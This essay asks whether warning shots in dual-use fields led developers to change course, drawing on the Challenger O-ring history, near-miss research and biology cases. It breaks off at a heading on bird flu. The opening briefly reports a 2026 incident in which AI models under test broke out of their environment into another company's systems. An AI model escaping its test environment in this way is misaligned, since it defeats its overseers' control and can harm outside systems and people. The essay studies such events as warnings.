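# Have early warning shots in dual-use technologies changed what developers do?

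## What is a warning shot, and how could we tell that one worked?

In writing about technological risk, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm or none but reveals that the same technology could do far more. For example, a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory and infects one technician, or a computer worm clogs thousands of machines but deletes nothing. The phrase has become common in discussions of artificial intelligence, especially since July 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited, that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, and that many people called the episode a warning shot. OpenAI used the phrase too,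 according to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026). Biotechnology, internet software, automated cars and automated trading had earlier warning shots, and enough years have passed to see what followed.

All of these are dual-use technologies, meaning they have valuable uses but can also cause serious harm, by accident or by misuse. Some writers consider only misuse. *What happened* (2026), an essay on the OpenAI incident, explains the term as one set of skills, such as hacking or biology, that people can use for good or harm. The definition should also cover accidents, since a pathogen can start an outbreak whether someone releases it deliberately or by mistake.

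"Developer" here means anyone who builds, tests or operates the technology, including laboratories and trading firms as well as AI companies. Governments, campaigners and the public also react to warnings, usually more visibly. The narrower question of whether developers changed what they did is harder to answer from the outside.

### Warning shots, warning signs and fire alarms

Some sources use a stricter definition than the one above. The strictest is in *Warning shot*, a topic entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people worry more about future ones and so lowers existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. A laboratory leak that infects one person would fall far short of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper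 on the race to build human-level AI, takes a middle position, using the term for a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" that does not threaten humanity.

Other writers don't require a disaster. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) requires only a public display of misalignment that stops short of existential harm. Misalignment here means that an AI system acts on aims its makers did not intend. Some people use the term more broadly, for any AI-caused event that inspires concern, according to *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer from AISafety.info.

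Two related terms add to the confusion. A warning sign is anything that raises concern about a risk, whether or not it does harm; the EA Forum entry gives an exceptionally persuasive book as a possible example. A fire alarm is more specific. The idea comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

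Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look panicky, so they glance at the others, who are also trying to look calm. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving stops being embarrassing. He argued that no comparable signal would ever come for advanced AI.

Grace (2021) doubts that even real fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the participants who sat among actors still stayed put. She thinks concern usually builds through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few people who speak up early and risk looking foolish. If she is right, a warning can influence developers gradually, and anyone looking only for abrupt reversals will miss that influence.

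Another kind of definition is based on the event's effect. In *What are the most plausible AI Safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) looked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI at the time. One reply objected that COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics under this definition. A worse problem for studying whether warning shots work is that it excludes any event that changed nobody's mind, so warning shots would succeed by definition.

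In a comment that a reader quoted under Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made the related complaint that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." One person sees a warning where another sees a small bug that an engineer can patch by the afternoon, and since nothing terrible happened, neither can settle the question by pointing to the damage. Defining a warning shot by what it reveals, rather than by how people react, avoids circular reasoning. But somebody still has to judge whether greater harm was really possible, which is often what people disagree about at the time.

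### Accidents, near misses and alarming results

Warnings come in at least three forms. A harmful accident injures someone or damages something, on a scale well below what the technology could do. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by chance. An alarming result harms nobody and may involve no malfunction. A properly controlled experiment can be alarming because it succeeds, as when a biologist deliberately makes a virus spread more easily in a sealed laboratory.

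Official vocabularies usually sort events into two categories rather than these three. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event that led to actual harm and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly have done so. Near misses count as hazards, and most alarming results would too.

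Developers react differently to accidents, near misses and alarming results. An accident has victims, who can sue. A near miss can be read as evidence either that disaster was close or that the safeguards held. The developer is often the only party that knows about an alarming result, and can decide how much publicity to give it.

Older industries record warnings even when nobody is alarmed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes three American examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reports of many events that could be precursors to large-scale harm, even if no harm was close. The National Institutes of Health count any escape of an organism from containment, including a spill, and the National Transportation Safety Board counts some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Such records help us judge whether warnings change what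 developers do, because they include the warnings that everyone ignored.

### A scale of responses

Take an invented company that delivers parcels by drone. A battery connector shakes loose in flight, and the drone drops into an empty street. The company's response could fall at any of four points:

- No change: the company expresses regret and goes on flying as before.
- Specific fix: it repairs the one fault that the incident exposed, in this case by fitting a better connector to every drone.
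- Process change: it makes a lasting change to how it designs, tests, monitors or approves its work. Every new part now goes on a vibration rig before it flies.
- Restraint: it stops, delays or gives up an activity because of the risk, for instance by no longer flying over streets.

A public statement does not show that a developer has changed what it does. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, tags some reports as "responses," and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the 48 incidents that had one. For a report to qualify, the organization allegedly responsible had to acknowledge the incident directly, but it did not have to explain what it was doing to prevent another.

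The four points describe kinds of response, and a later one is not always better. For example, a two-week pause counts as restraint, but a permanent vibration test may prevent more crashes. Three further questions help in judging a response.

The first is whether the change lasted. A process change or a period of restraint counts as a course correction only if it outlasts public attention to the incident.

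It also matters whether the developer acted voluntarily or under compulsion. Many cases will be mixed, because companies often act just before a regulator would have forced them to. *Strategic Preemption* gives a theoretical reason to expect little voluntary change. It models a winner-takes-all race in which the harm from a disaster lowers the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally. A frightening event raises everyone's estimate of that harm, but it doesn't change the advantage of leading over following, so developers still have the same reason to hurry. In the model, only something that alters the payoffs, such as legal liability, changes behavior. The result applies to one stylized race and may not fit car makers or trading firms, which can accept second place.

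The response lag is the time from the warning to the date the correction takes effect, which can be long after the correction is announced. The US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska. But the act phased in double hulls for tankers, so the lag for any given ship could be far longer than a year.

### Would it have happened anyway?

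The effect of a warning is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the warning, and nobody can observe what it would have done. Suppose the drone company doubles its testing in the year after the fall, from 100 hours per model to 200, but its managers had ordered the vibration rig three months before the accident. The accident might have caused the whole increase, brought it forward by a year, or only given the company a way to explain an increase that would have happened anyway.

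Internal records, such as dated budgets, minutes and test plans, are probably the best evidence of whether a warning shot changed what a developer did. If managers turned down a proposal before the accident and approved it the week after, that is strong evidence of an effect. A purchase order from before the accident is strong evidence that the change was already under way. Public explanations are much weaker evidence, since a company has reasons to present any improvement as a lesson learned.

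The timing of a change in developers' behavior can help show whether a warning shot worked if there is an earlier trend to compare it with. If testing had risen by ten hours a year for a decade, another ten-hour rise after the warning shot could just be the trend continuing, but a hundred-hour rise would need another explanation.

The third option is a comparison with a similar firm that had no accident. If a rival went from 100 hours to 160 over the same year, the estimated effect is the first firm's change minus the rival's:

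(200 − 100) − (160 − 100) = 40 hours

This works only if the two firms would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and if the rival did not also react to the accident. The second condition may not hold for warning shots, which are often public. If the rival read the news and became more cautious too, 40 hours underestimates the warning's effect.

Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects twelve from nuclear power, fossil fuels, medicine and other fields, rates the harm in each and notes what followed. Six of them serve as examples here.

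| Event | Harm, as AI Impacts rated it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated (public in 1972) | Significant locally | US National Research Act of 1974; ethics review boards |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident (1979) | Too small to measure | Reinforced safety rules that were already tightening |
| Discovery of the ozone hole (1985) | Significant regionally | Montreal Protocol of 1987, phasing out the chemicals responsible |
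| Chernobyl reactor disaster (1986) | Catastrophic locally, significant regionally | Italy closed its nuclear plants; the USSR slowed construction; two new treaties |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep (1997) | None | European opposition to genetically modified organisms rose; a de facto EU moratorium |
| Hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory (2019) | Significant globally | Attempts to ban some virus research; no significant policy change |

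The size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the response. The birth of Dolly, a healthy cloned sheep, was followed by a moratorium. The COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions and whose origin remains disputed, was followed by almost no change in what developers do.

The list also shows how hard it is to tell whether an event caused a later change. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States had already set up its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in 1975, and utilities had already canceled many planned reactors. AI Impacts attributes the same rise in European opposition to both Dolly and mad cow disease. It attributes the 1974 research act to both Tuskegee and a study at Willowbrook in New York, where researchers deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis. In each pair, either event might have been enough alone, or neither might have been. Public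 concern about climate change rose soon after the Exxon Valdez spill, but AI Impacts judges the two mostly unrelated.

The list is also not a fair sample. It consists of events that campaigners could use, so warnings that were soon forgotten are mostly missing, and AI Impacts cautions that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly or check that they were representative. Most of the outcomes are also actions by governments or voters. One exception came after the 1964 scandal over New York doctors who had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. More research hospitals then set up their own review committees, though they were also under pressure from lawsuits and congressional hearings at the time.

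Failed warning shots are easier to find in AI, where they are recent. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several incidents that revealed similar dangers in the nine months before the Hugging Face breach. Most of these incidents drew little reaction from the press or policymakers. The essay tentatively suggests that the breach got more attention partly because the AI companies themselves stressed that it mattered. Anyone who studied only the breach would overestimate how reliably such events get noticed.

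### Why it matters whether developers learn

Small failures can also make people less alert to danger. Normalization of deviance, or normalization for short, is the process by which people come to accept repeated failures as ordinary when none ends in disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) compares a similar process to a frog being slowly boiled. It lists suddenness among the conditions a warning must meet to produce effective action, because people adjust to dangers that arrive gradually.

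A commenter on Elmore's post defended learning from AI failures as they occur by analogy with aviation. Investigators take each crash apart, engineers study the details, and flying becomes safer in ways that theorizing beforehand could never have achieved. On this view, an accident is valuable mainly for the information it provides, and public alarm is secondary. Elmore's reply to the general hope of learning from failures is that people recognize a warning only if they already understand the danger it points to, so persuasion has to come first.

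Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps so that developers can fix problems found at one step before the next, is consistent with the commenter's view. It depends on early failures being small, on developers treating them as evidence about larger ones, and on how quickly developers respond. If a developer needs two years to change its testing and releases a more powerful system every six months, it will release four of them before the change takes effect.

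## Do organizations learn from near misses and small failures?

The idea of the normalization of deviance comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The rubber seals in those joints, called O-rings, had come back damaged from earlier flights, but NASA kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the idea famous with a 1996 book on the accident, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Other researchers have since looked for similar behavior in experiments and in industry-wide safety records.

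### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two O-rings sealed each joint, one as a backup, and a layer of putty was supposed to shield both from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how the two organizations abandoned that expectation over nine years.

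The first warning came from a ground test in 1977, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The metal on either side of the joint was supposed to squeeze the rings tighter, but it bent apart by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disagreed and wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." He drafted two more memos objecting to the design, in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned of "catastrophic failure." Investigators later found no reply to either memo. NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but did not redesign the joint.

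In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the primary rings. This was the deepest such damage ever found in a joint between segments, but no one reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. More tests in 1982 persuaded managers at Marshall that the backup ring might not seal once pressure in the motor had built up, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the commission that they had still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

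The tenth shuttle flight, in February 1984, came back with damage in two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still hold. NASA treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin, and went from accepting no damage to accepting up to 0.090 inches. It recorded that the damage was no reason to delay launches and that some erosion was possible on future flights.

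NASA headquarters asked for a review of the joints in April 1984. Thiokol sent a plan that May but didn't give its final answer until August 1985, after the shuttle had flown eight more times.

NASA's preflight leak test probably made the O-ring problem worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. Over time they raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and the higher pressure seems to have blown holes in the putty, giving hot gas a path to the rings. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol suspected this by the spring of 1984. Boosters from two of the first nine flights showed signs of heat or erosion at an O-ring (the boosters from one other flight sank at sea), as did boosters from twelve of the next fifteen.

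Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision to fly made sense to the people who made it, because of how the warnings reached them. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. On the January 1985 flight, for example, soot got past a primary ring and heat reached the backup, but the joints were at 53°F, colder than on any earlier launch. Eventually the damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

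The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. The company's managers overruled them, and the joints were at about 31°F when the shuttle took off.

Vaughan and the commission disagree about what went wrong, which affects what a remedy would look like. The commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers objected, and that they would probably have stopped it if they had. That suggests the remedy is better reporting. Vaughan holds that the O-ring problem was known inside the agency, but that senior reviewers depended on the analysis of the project engineers, who reported that the damage was safe to fly with. On her account, more reports of that kind would not have helped. She calls this structural secrecy, to distinguish it from deliberately hiding bad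 news.

She also notes that NASA did halt flights for problems that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It came to accept ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. The shuttle came back from every mission with something wrong, and an AI company that sees minor misbehavior in every round of testing would be in a similar position.

We can't tell from one disaster how typical this is. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that after a serious accident investigators look for earlier warnings and almost always find some, while nobody catalogs the near misses that led to nothing. To judge whether three near misses were a warning that a tank would explode, we would need to know how many near misses the other tanks had. The shuttle had many anomalies that never caused an accident, and engineers may have been right to accept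 some of them.

### Judging near misses as successes

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because the researcher decides who hears about a near miss. The first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) described a project manager's decisions and asked people to rate the manager. The project ended in success, failure, or a near miss. Participants included students and NASA employees and contractors. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the one who succeeded, and rated the manager whose project failed differently from both.

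Managers who get full credit for a lucky outcome have little reason to investigate it, so their organization may not learn from it. An organization that judges people by results will also tend to promote some who took bad risks and were lucky.

The second set of studies tested how people act after learning about near misses. Students made daily operating decisions in a simulated space mission, where they risked damaging a vehicle's wheels and had money or other payoffs at stake. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

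Participants who had heard about near misses felt that the situation was less dangerous, but they did not necessarily lower the probability they assigned to failure. This suggests that their sense of safety did not come from correctly revising the odds because the mission had survived before. If so, showing managers the correct probability may not be enough, since they can accept the number and still feel safe.

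Not every near miss reassures people. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published further experiments, with settings that included cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen went on to underestimate later dangers and take more risks. The researchers call a near miss seen this way "resilient," and one seen as a disaster that almost happened "vulnerable." The same event can often be seen either way. Sandman gives the example of a driver who looks at a phone, swerves, and gets back into lane just in time. The driver could conclude "I'm a really good driver!" or that texting is dangerous.

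According to Sandman's account of the research, resilient near misses substantially reduced the precautions people took. People who heard about a vulnerable near miss were only about as careful as people who had heard of no near miss at all. Frightening presentation seems to cancel the false reassurance without adding much caution, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a well-publicized near miss will make developers more careful. Sandman makes an exception for really vivid events such as Three Mile Island. Even there, the public saw proof that reactors could go badly wrong, while the nuclear industry pointed out that very little radiation had escaped and nobody had died.

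People also differ in how they react to near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. Scores on it predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. An organization's reaction to a near miss may therefore depend partly on who reads the report. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which short messages from the organization led people to judge near misses more critically.

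Most of these studies tested individuals who read short descriptions and had little to lose. A real safety team can argue, run tests and consult records, which might correct the error. But NASA's team did all of that, and its tests supported the decision to fly.

### How much should a near miss count?

A small calculation shows what is at stake in counting near misses as successes. Suppose a company has launched 20 rockets without a failure, but six of the launches were near misses, each with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A standard rule for estimating risk from a short record, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is:

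estimated risk = (failures + 1) / (launches + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of failures and 2 to the total keeps the estimate above zero when nothing has gone wrong yet. If the company counts its near misses as successes, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 4.5 percent. If it counts each as a tenth of a failure, the six near misses add up to 0.6 failures, and the estimate is (0.6 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 7.3 percent.

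With only 20 launches, the rule's built-in starting values account for most of both figures. The gap widens as the record grows:

| Record | Near misses count as successes | Each counts as a tenth of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 launches, 6 near misses, no failures | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| 200 launches, 60 near misses, no failures | 0.5% | 3.5% |

In the second row the company that ignores its near misses believes its rockets are about seven times safer than the other method implies.

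However, the longer record also casts doubt on the one-in-ten figure. At those odds, a company would get through six near misses unharmed 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power), so surviving them is very weak evidence about whether the odds were one in ten. It would get through 60 only about 0.2 percent of the time, so a company that did should suspect that its near misses were less dangerous than that.

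Sandman makes the same point without the arithmetic. Safety professionals think they know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident, so they take more near misses to mean more danger. Most other people don't know the ratio. To them, each near miss that ends well is evidence that near misses usually end well, so it is rational for them to feel somewhat reassured.

Normalization is partly a reasonable inference taken too far. Before Challenger, 14 shuttle flights had returned with signs of heat, leakage or erosion at the O-rings. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster (a figure invented for illustration), all 14 would have returned safely about 23 percent of the time. Safe returns alone could not rule out a risk that no one would knowingly have accepted. NASA needed other evidence to estimate the odds, such as laboratory tests of cold O-rings.

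### What rocket and airline records suggest

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied whether the chance of a successful orbital rocket launch depended on how many successes and failures the launching organization already had. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

One plausible reason is that failed launches are hard to hide (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010) and trigger investigations. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months (strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*). Few near misses are investigated nearly as thoroughly.

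But the loss of Columbia is also some evidence against the claim that lessons from failure last. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept it much as it had accepted O-ring damage. Shortly after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a similar piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and expressed doubt that foam was the cause.

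Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, lists many changes that NASA made after Challenger. The agency reviewed every problem on its list of critical parts, set up databases to track anomalies over time, let engineers take part in every level of the launch reviews, and had astronauts sign the final authorization. It also created a new safety office at headquarters. However, that office never got the direct authority the commission had called for, and the safety staff at each NASA center still got their funding from the activities they checked. Budget cuts later reduced the safety workforce, the International Space Station brought new deadlines, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle.

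Several of these process changes did not last, so they do not count as course corrections. Vaughan cautions that hindsight also biases this judgment against NASA. Nobody can count the accidents that the changes prevented in the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia disasters.

Pressure for speed affected even NASA's effort to change its culture after Columbia. On December 16, 2003, the agency posted a request for a contractor to help, with proposals due by January 6. It later extended the deadline by ten days.

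Airlines offer a better test of learning from near misses, because accidents are rare and smaller incidents are common. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) uses data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its fixed-effects Poisson regression models counts of events and compares each airline with its own record at other times, so that a permanently careful airline does not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

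The split between obvious and unobvious danger matches both the experiments and Vaughan's observation that NASA halted flights over a cracked fuel duct but not over eroded seals. It also makes near misses less useful as an early warning system, because an obvious danger would probably have got attention anyway, while ambiguous incidents need a formal process to catch them. A further obstacle, according to Georgetown University's account of the study, is that managers settle into established routines after a run of success and search less for ways to improve.

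The US airline industry is also a favorable case for learning. By the time of the study, it had cut its risk to about 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. If airlines miss the less obvious warnings, organizations with less experience investigating incidents may do worse.

### A regression that finds learning in random data

Some of the statistical evidence that organizations learn from failure may be an illusion. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the method behind much of it, including the rocket study. The standard regression is:

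failure on this attempt = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures) + error

"Failure" is 1 if the attempt fails and 0 if it succeeds. The letters a, b and c stand for the numbers that best fit the data. If c is negative, each past failure is associated with a lower risk of failure on the next attempt, which researchers interpret as learning.

Bennett and Snyder tested the regression on data in which learning was impossible. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In their main example, six attempts failed. The regression still showed a statistically significant effect, with each past failure appearing to cut the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the entire risk.

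The cause is how the data divide into groups. Each group contains all the attempts that share the same number of past failures, so a new failure always ends the group. In the example, the first failure came on attempt 11, so the first group is ten successes followed by one failure. Every later group is also a run of successes that ends in a failure, except the last, which may end without one.

Within each group, then, the one failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. A line fitted to the group slopes upward, as if successes made failure more likely. But the true risk does not rise over the 1,000 attempts, so another variable has to bring the prediction back down. The only one available is the count of past failures, which goes up by one as each new group begins. The regression therefore gives past failures a negative coefficient, which makes it look as though the organization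 has learned from them.

A second fault makes the illusion look statistically significant. Ordinary significance tests assume that the effect of any one random event eventually dies away. In a running total the effect is permanent, so chance variations accumulate and the usual thresholds no longer apply. Econometricians call this the unit root problem. Bennett and Snyder repeated their simulation 1,000 times. About 5 percent of the results should have passed the usual significance test by chance, but most of the results passed.

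Bennett and Snyder then analyzed records of real liver transplants in the United States, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day. The standard regression found apparent learning there too. Each past death at a hospital seemed to lower the risk of another by about 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, chance alone produced an apparent effect of about 0.35 points, twice as large.

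Their alternative drops the running totals and counts only recent failures:

failure on this attempt = a + c × (failures in the last few attempts) + error

In simulations without learning, this version found none. When each failure in the last five simulated attempts lowered the risk by one percentage point, its estimates of that effect averaged one percentage point.

The new version covered more than 111,000 transplants from 1989 to 2011 and found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, patients were more likely to die when the previous patient at the same hospital had died within a day. Their risk was about 0.74 percentage points higher than the normal risk of just over 1 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and both deaths may have had a common cause, such as a staffing problem. Deaths further back, up to ten operations earlier, had no clear relationship with the current patient's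 outcome.

This narrow test would miss a hospital that took a year to revise its procedures, or one that learned from a death elsewhere. The records identify only the hospital, so the test might also miss a surgeon who learned a great deal. Bennett and Snyder say that they have not ruled out learning from failure, and that other studies may have used controls that reduce the two faults.

Their critique affects some published studies more than others. The rocket study predicted failures from running totals of past successes and failures, the method that produces false evidence of learning, so its main result is now hard to rely on. Staats and Gino used the same method in a 2013 study of heart surgeons and found the opposite, that surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The method is biased toward showing learning from failure, so the bias can't easily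 explain that finding. The airline study's result on accidents could be vulnerable if it depends on similar totals. The bias is less able to explain the study's contrast between obvious and unobvious near misses, because near misses are a different kind of event from the accidents they are meant to help prevent. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments do not use running totals to predict failures.

Studies that watch people at work are also unaffected, and they tend to find little learning. Bennett and Snyder cite research on hospital nurses by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the everyday errors that staff encountered. When Edmondson asked executives about failures in their organizations, they usually said that 2 to 5 percent deserved blame but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame have good reason to hide small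 failures, which prevents others from learning from them.

Bennett and Snyder suggest that researchers compare organizations that work in different ways, not just ask whether organizations learn on average. For example, a study could test whether recent failures reduce later ones more at hospitals where staff can report errors without punishment than at hospitals where they can't. That would show which practices help, even if most organizations learn very little.

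## Did biologists stop when an experiment looked dangerous?

At least four times between 1974 and 2024, biologists had to decide whether to stop work because of an argument that it was dangerous, without an accident to investigate. They stopped some of the work in three of those cases. Warnings about rockets and aircraft usually come from something going wrong, but several of the best-known warnings in biology were alarming results or concerned experiments that nobody had done yet.

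### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have assembled from more than one organism. Biologists learned to copy it inside bacteria in the early 1970s, and some soon worried that a harmless gut bacterium carrying harmful genes could escape and make people ill. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiments: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and adding genes from animal viruses. Berg had already postponed his own experiment of the second kind. The letter had no legal force, but biologists generally complied.

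The deferral lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued Guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH funding.

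In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article for MIT Technology Review, the historian Luis Campos calls the Asilomar meeting "incredibly messy and human." Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and by his account the participants didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks. If so, fear of lawsuits was part of the reason for the guidelines, though people usually credit the scientists' conscience and often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves.

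Critics also object that the scientists kept the agenda narrow. Technical questions dominated, and Ornes notes that nobody discussed who the technology would affect. The organizers had chosen to exclude biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The narrow agenda helped the participants agree within four days, but it also left the decision about which risks counted mostly to people who wanted to do the experiments.

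Outsiders soon pressured biologists anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and members of Congress later introduced several bills to regulate the field, none of which passed. NIH began relaxing its Guidelines in 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments from them.

By then many biologists, including some who had signed the letter, thought they had exaggerated the danger. Researchers have since done a vast number of these experiments without causing any known epidemic. That alone doesn't show whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked. But no known epidemic followed even after NIH relaxed the precautions and the number of experiments soared, which suggests that most of the fears were exaggerated. This is weaker evidence about the few experiments that remained under strict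 rules.

The 1974 letter was an act of restraint, and the Guidelines were a process change that has lasted long enough to count as a course correction. NIH has kept adjusting them. In 2019 it cut duplicate reporting for clinical trials of gene therapy, and in April 2024 it announced further amendments, which took effect on September 30, 2024 (NIH, 2024).

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards in biomedical laboratories, including natural germs that cause human disease, and remove "red tape" for low-risk research. NIH also drafted a standard template for reporting incidents. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The Guidelines still apply, because the new policy would take effect only six months after NIH publishes a final version.

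Both the old rules and the proposed ones bind only institutions that take NIH money, and other laboratories can choose whether to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

### Mousepox

A team in Canberra, led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, modified the mousepox virus to make mice infertile and so control mouse plagues. In early 2001 the team reported that the modified virus had unexpectedly killed mice, including many that the team had vaccinated. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and the worry was that somebody could alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the human vaccine.

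The mousepox researchers raised the alarm themselves by publishing their results, but nobody paused any research. In 2003 a group at Saint Louis University reported an even more lethal mousepox virus, which it had made to test defenses.

Publishing the paper alerted potential attackers to the danger, as well as the people who would have to defend against it. Two other Canberra virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that scientists could have predicted the result from earlier work. If they were right, keeping the paper secret would have protected little, and a reviewer who asked the right question could have spotted the danger before the virus existed.

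In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report's main proposal was to review seven kinds of experiment before they begin, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. Local biosafety committees, which already existed under the NIH Guidelines, would have done the first check, extending the system that grew out of Asilomar to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. The report left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. The government adopted another of its proposals the same year by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

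It is hard to say how much of this was due to the mousepox experiment. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in late 2001, and the report's title suggests that terrorism weighed more heavily. A federal policy for identifying and overseeing such research came only on March 29, 2012, 11 years after the mousepox paper, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, published by the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). The policy covered seven categories of experiment, but only with 15 listed agents and toxins. Mousepox was not among them, so the policy would not have covered a repeat of the Canberra experiment.

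For the developers, mousepox counts as no change. The government made a process change, late and mostly for other reasons.

### The bird flu pause

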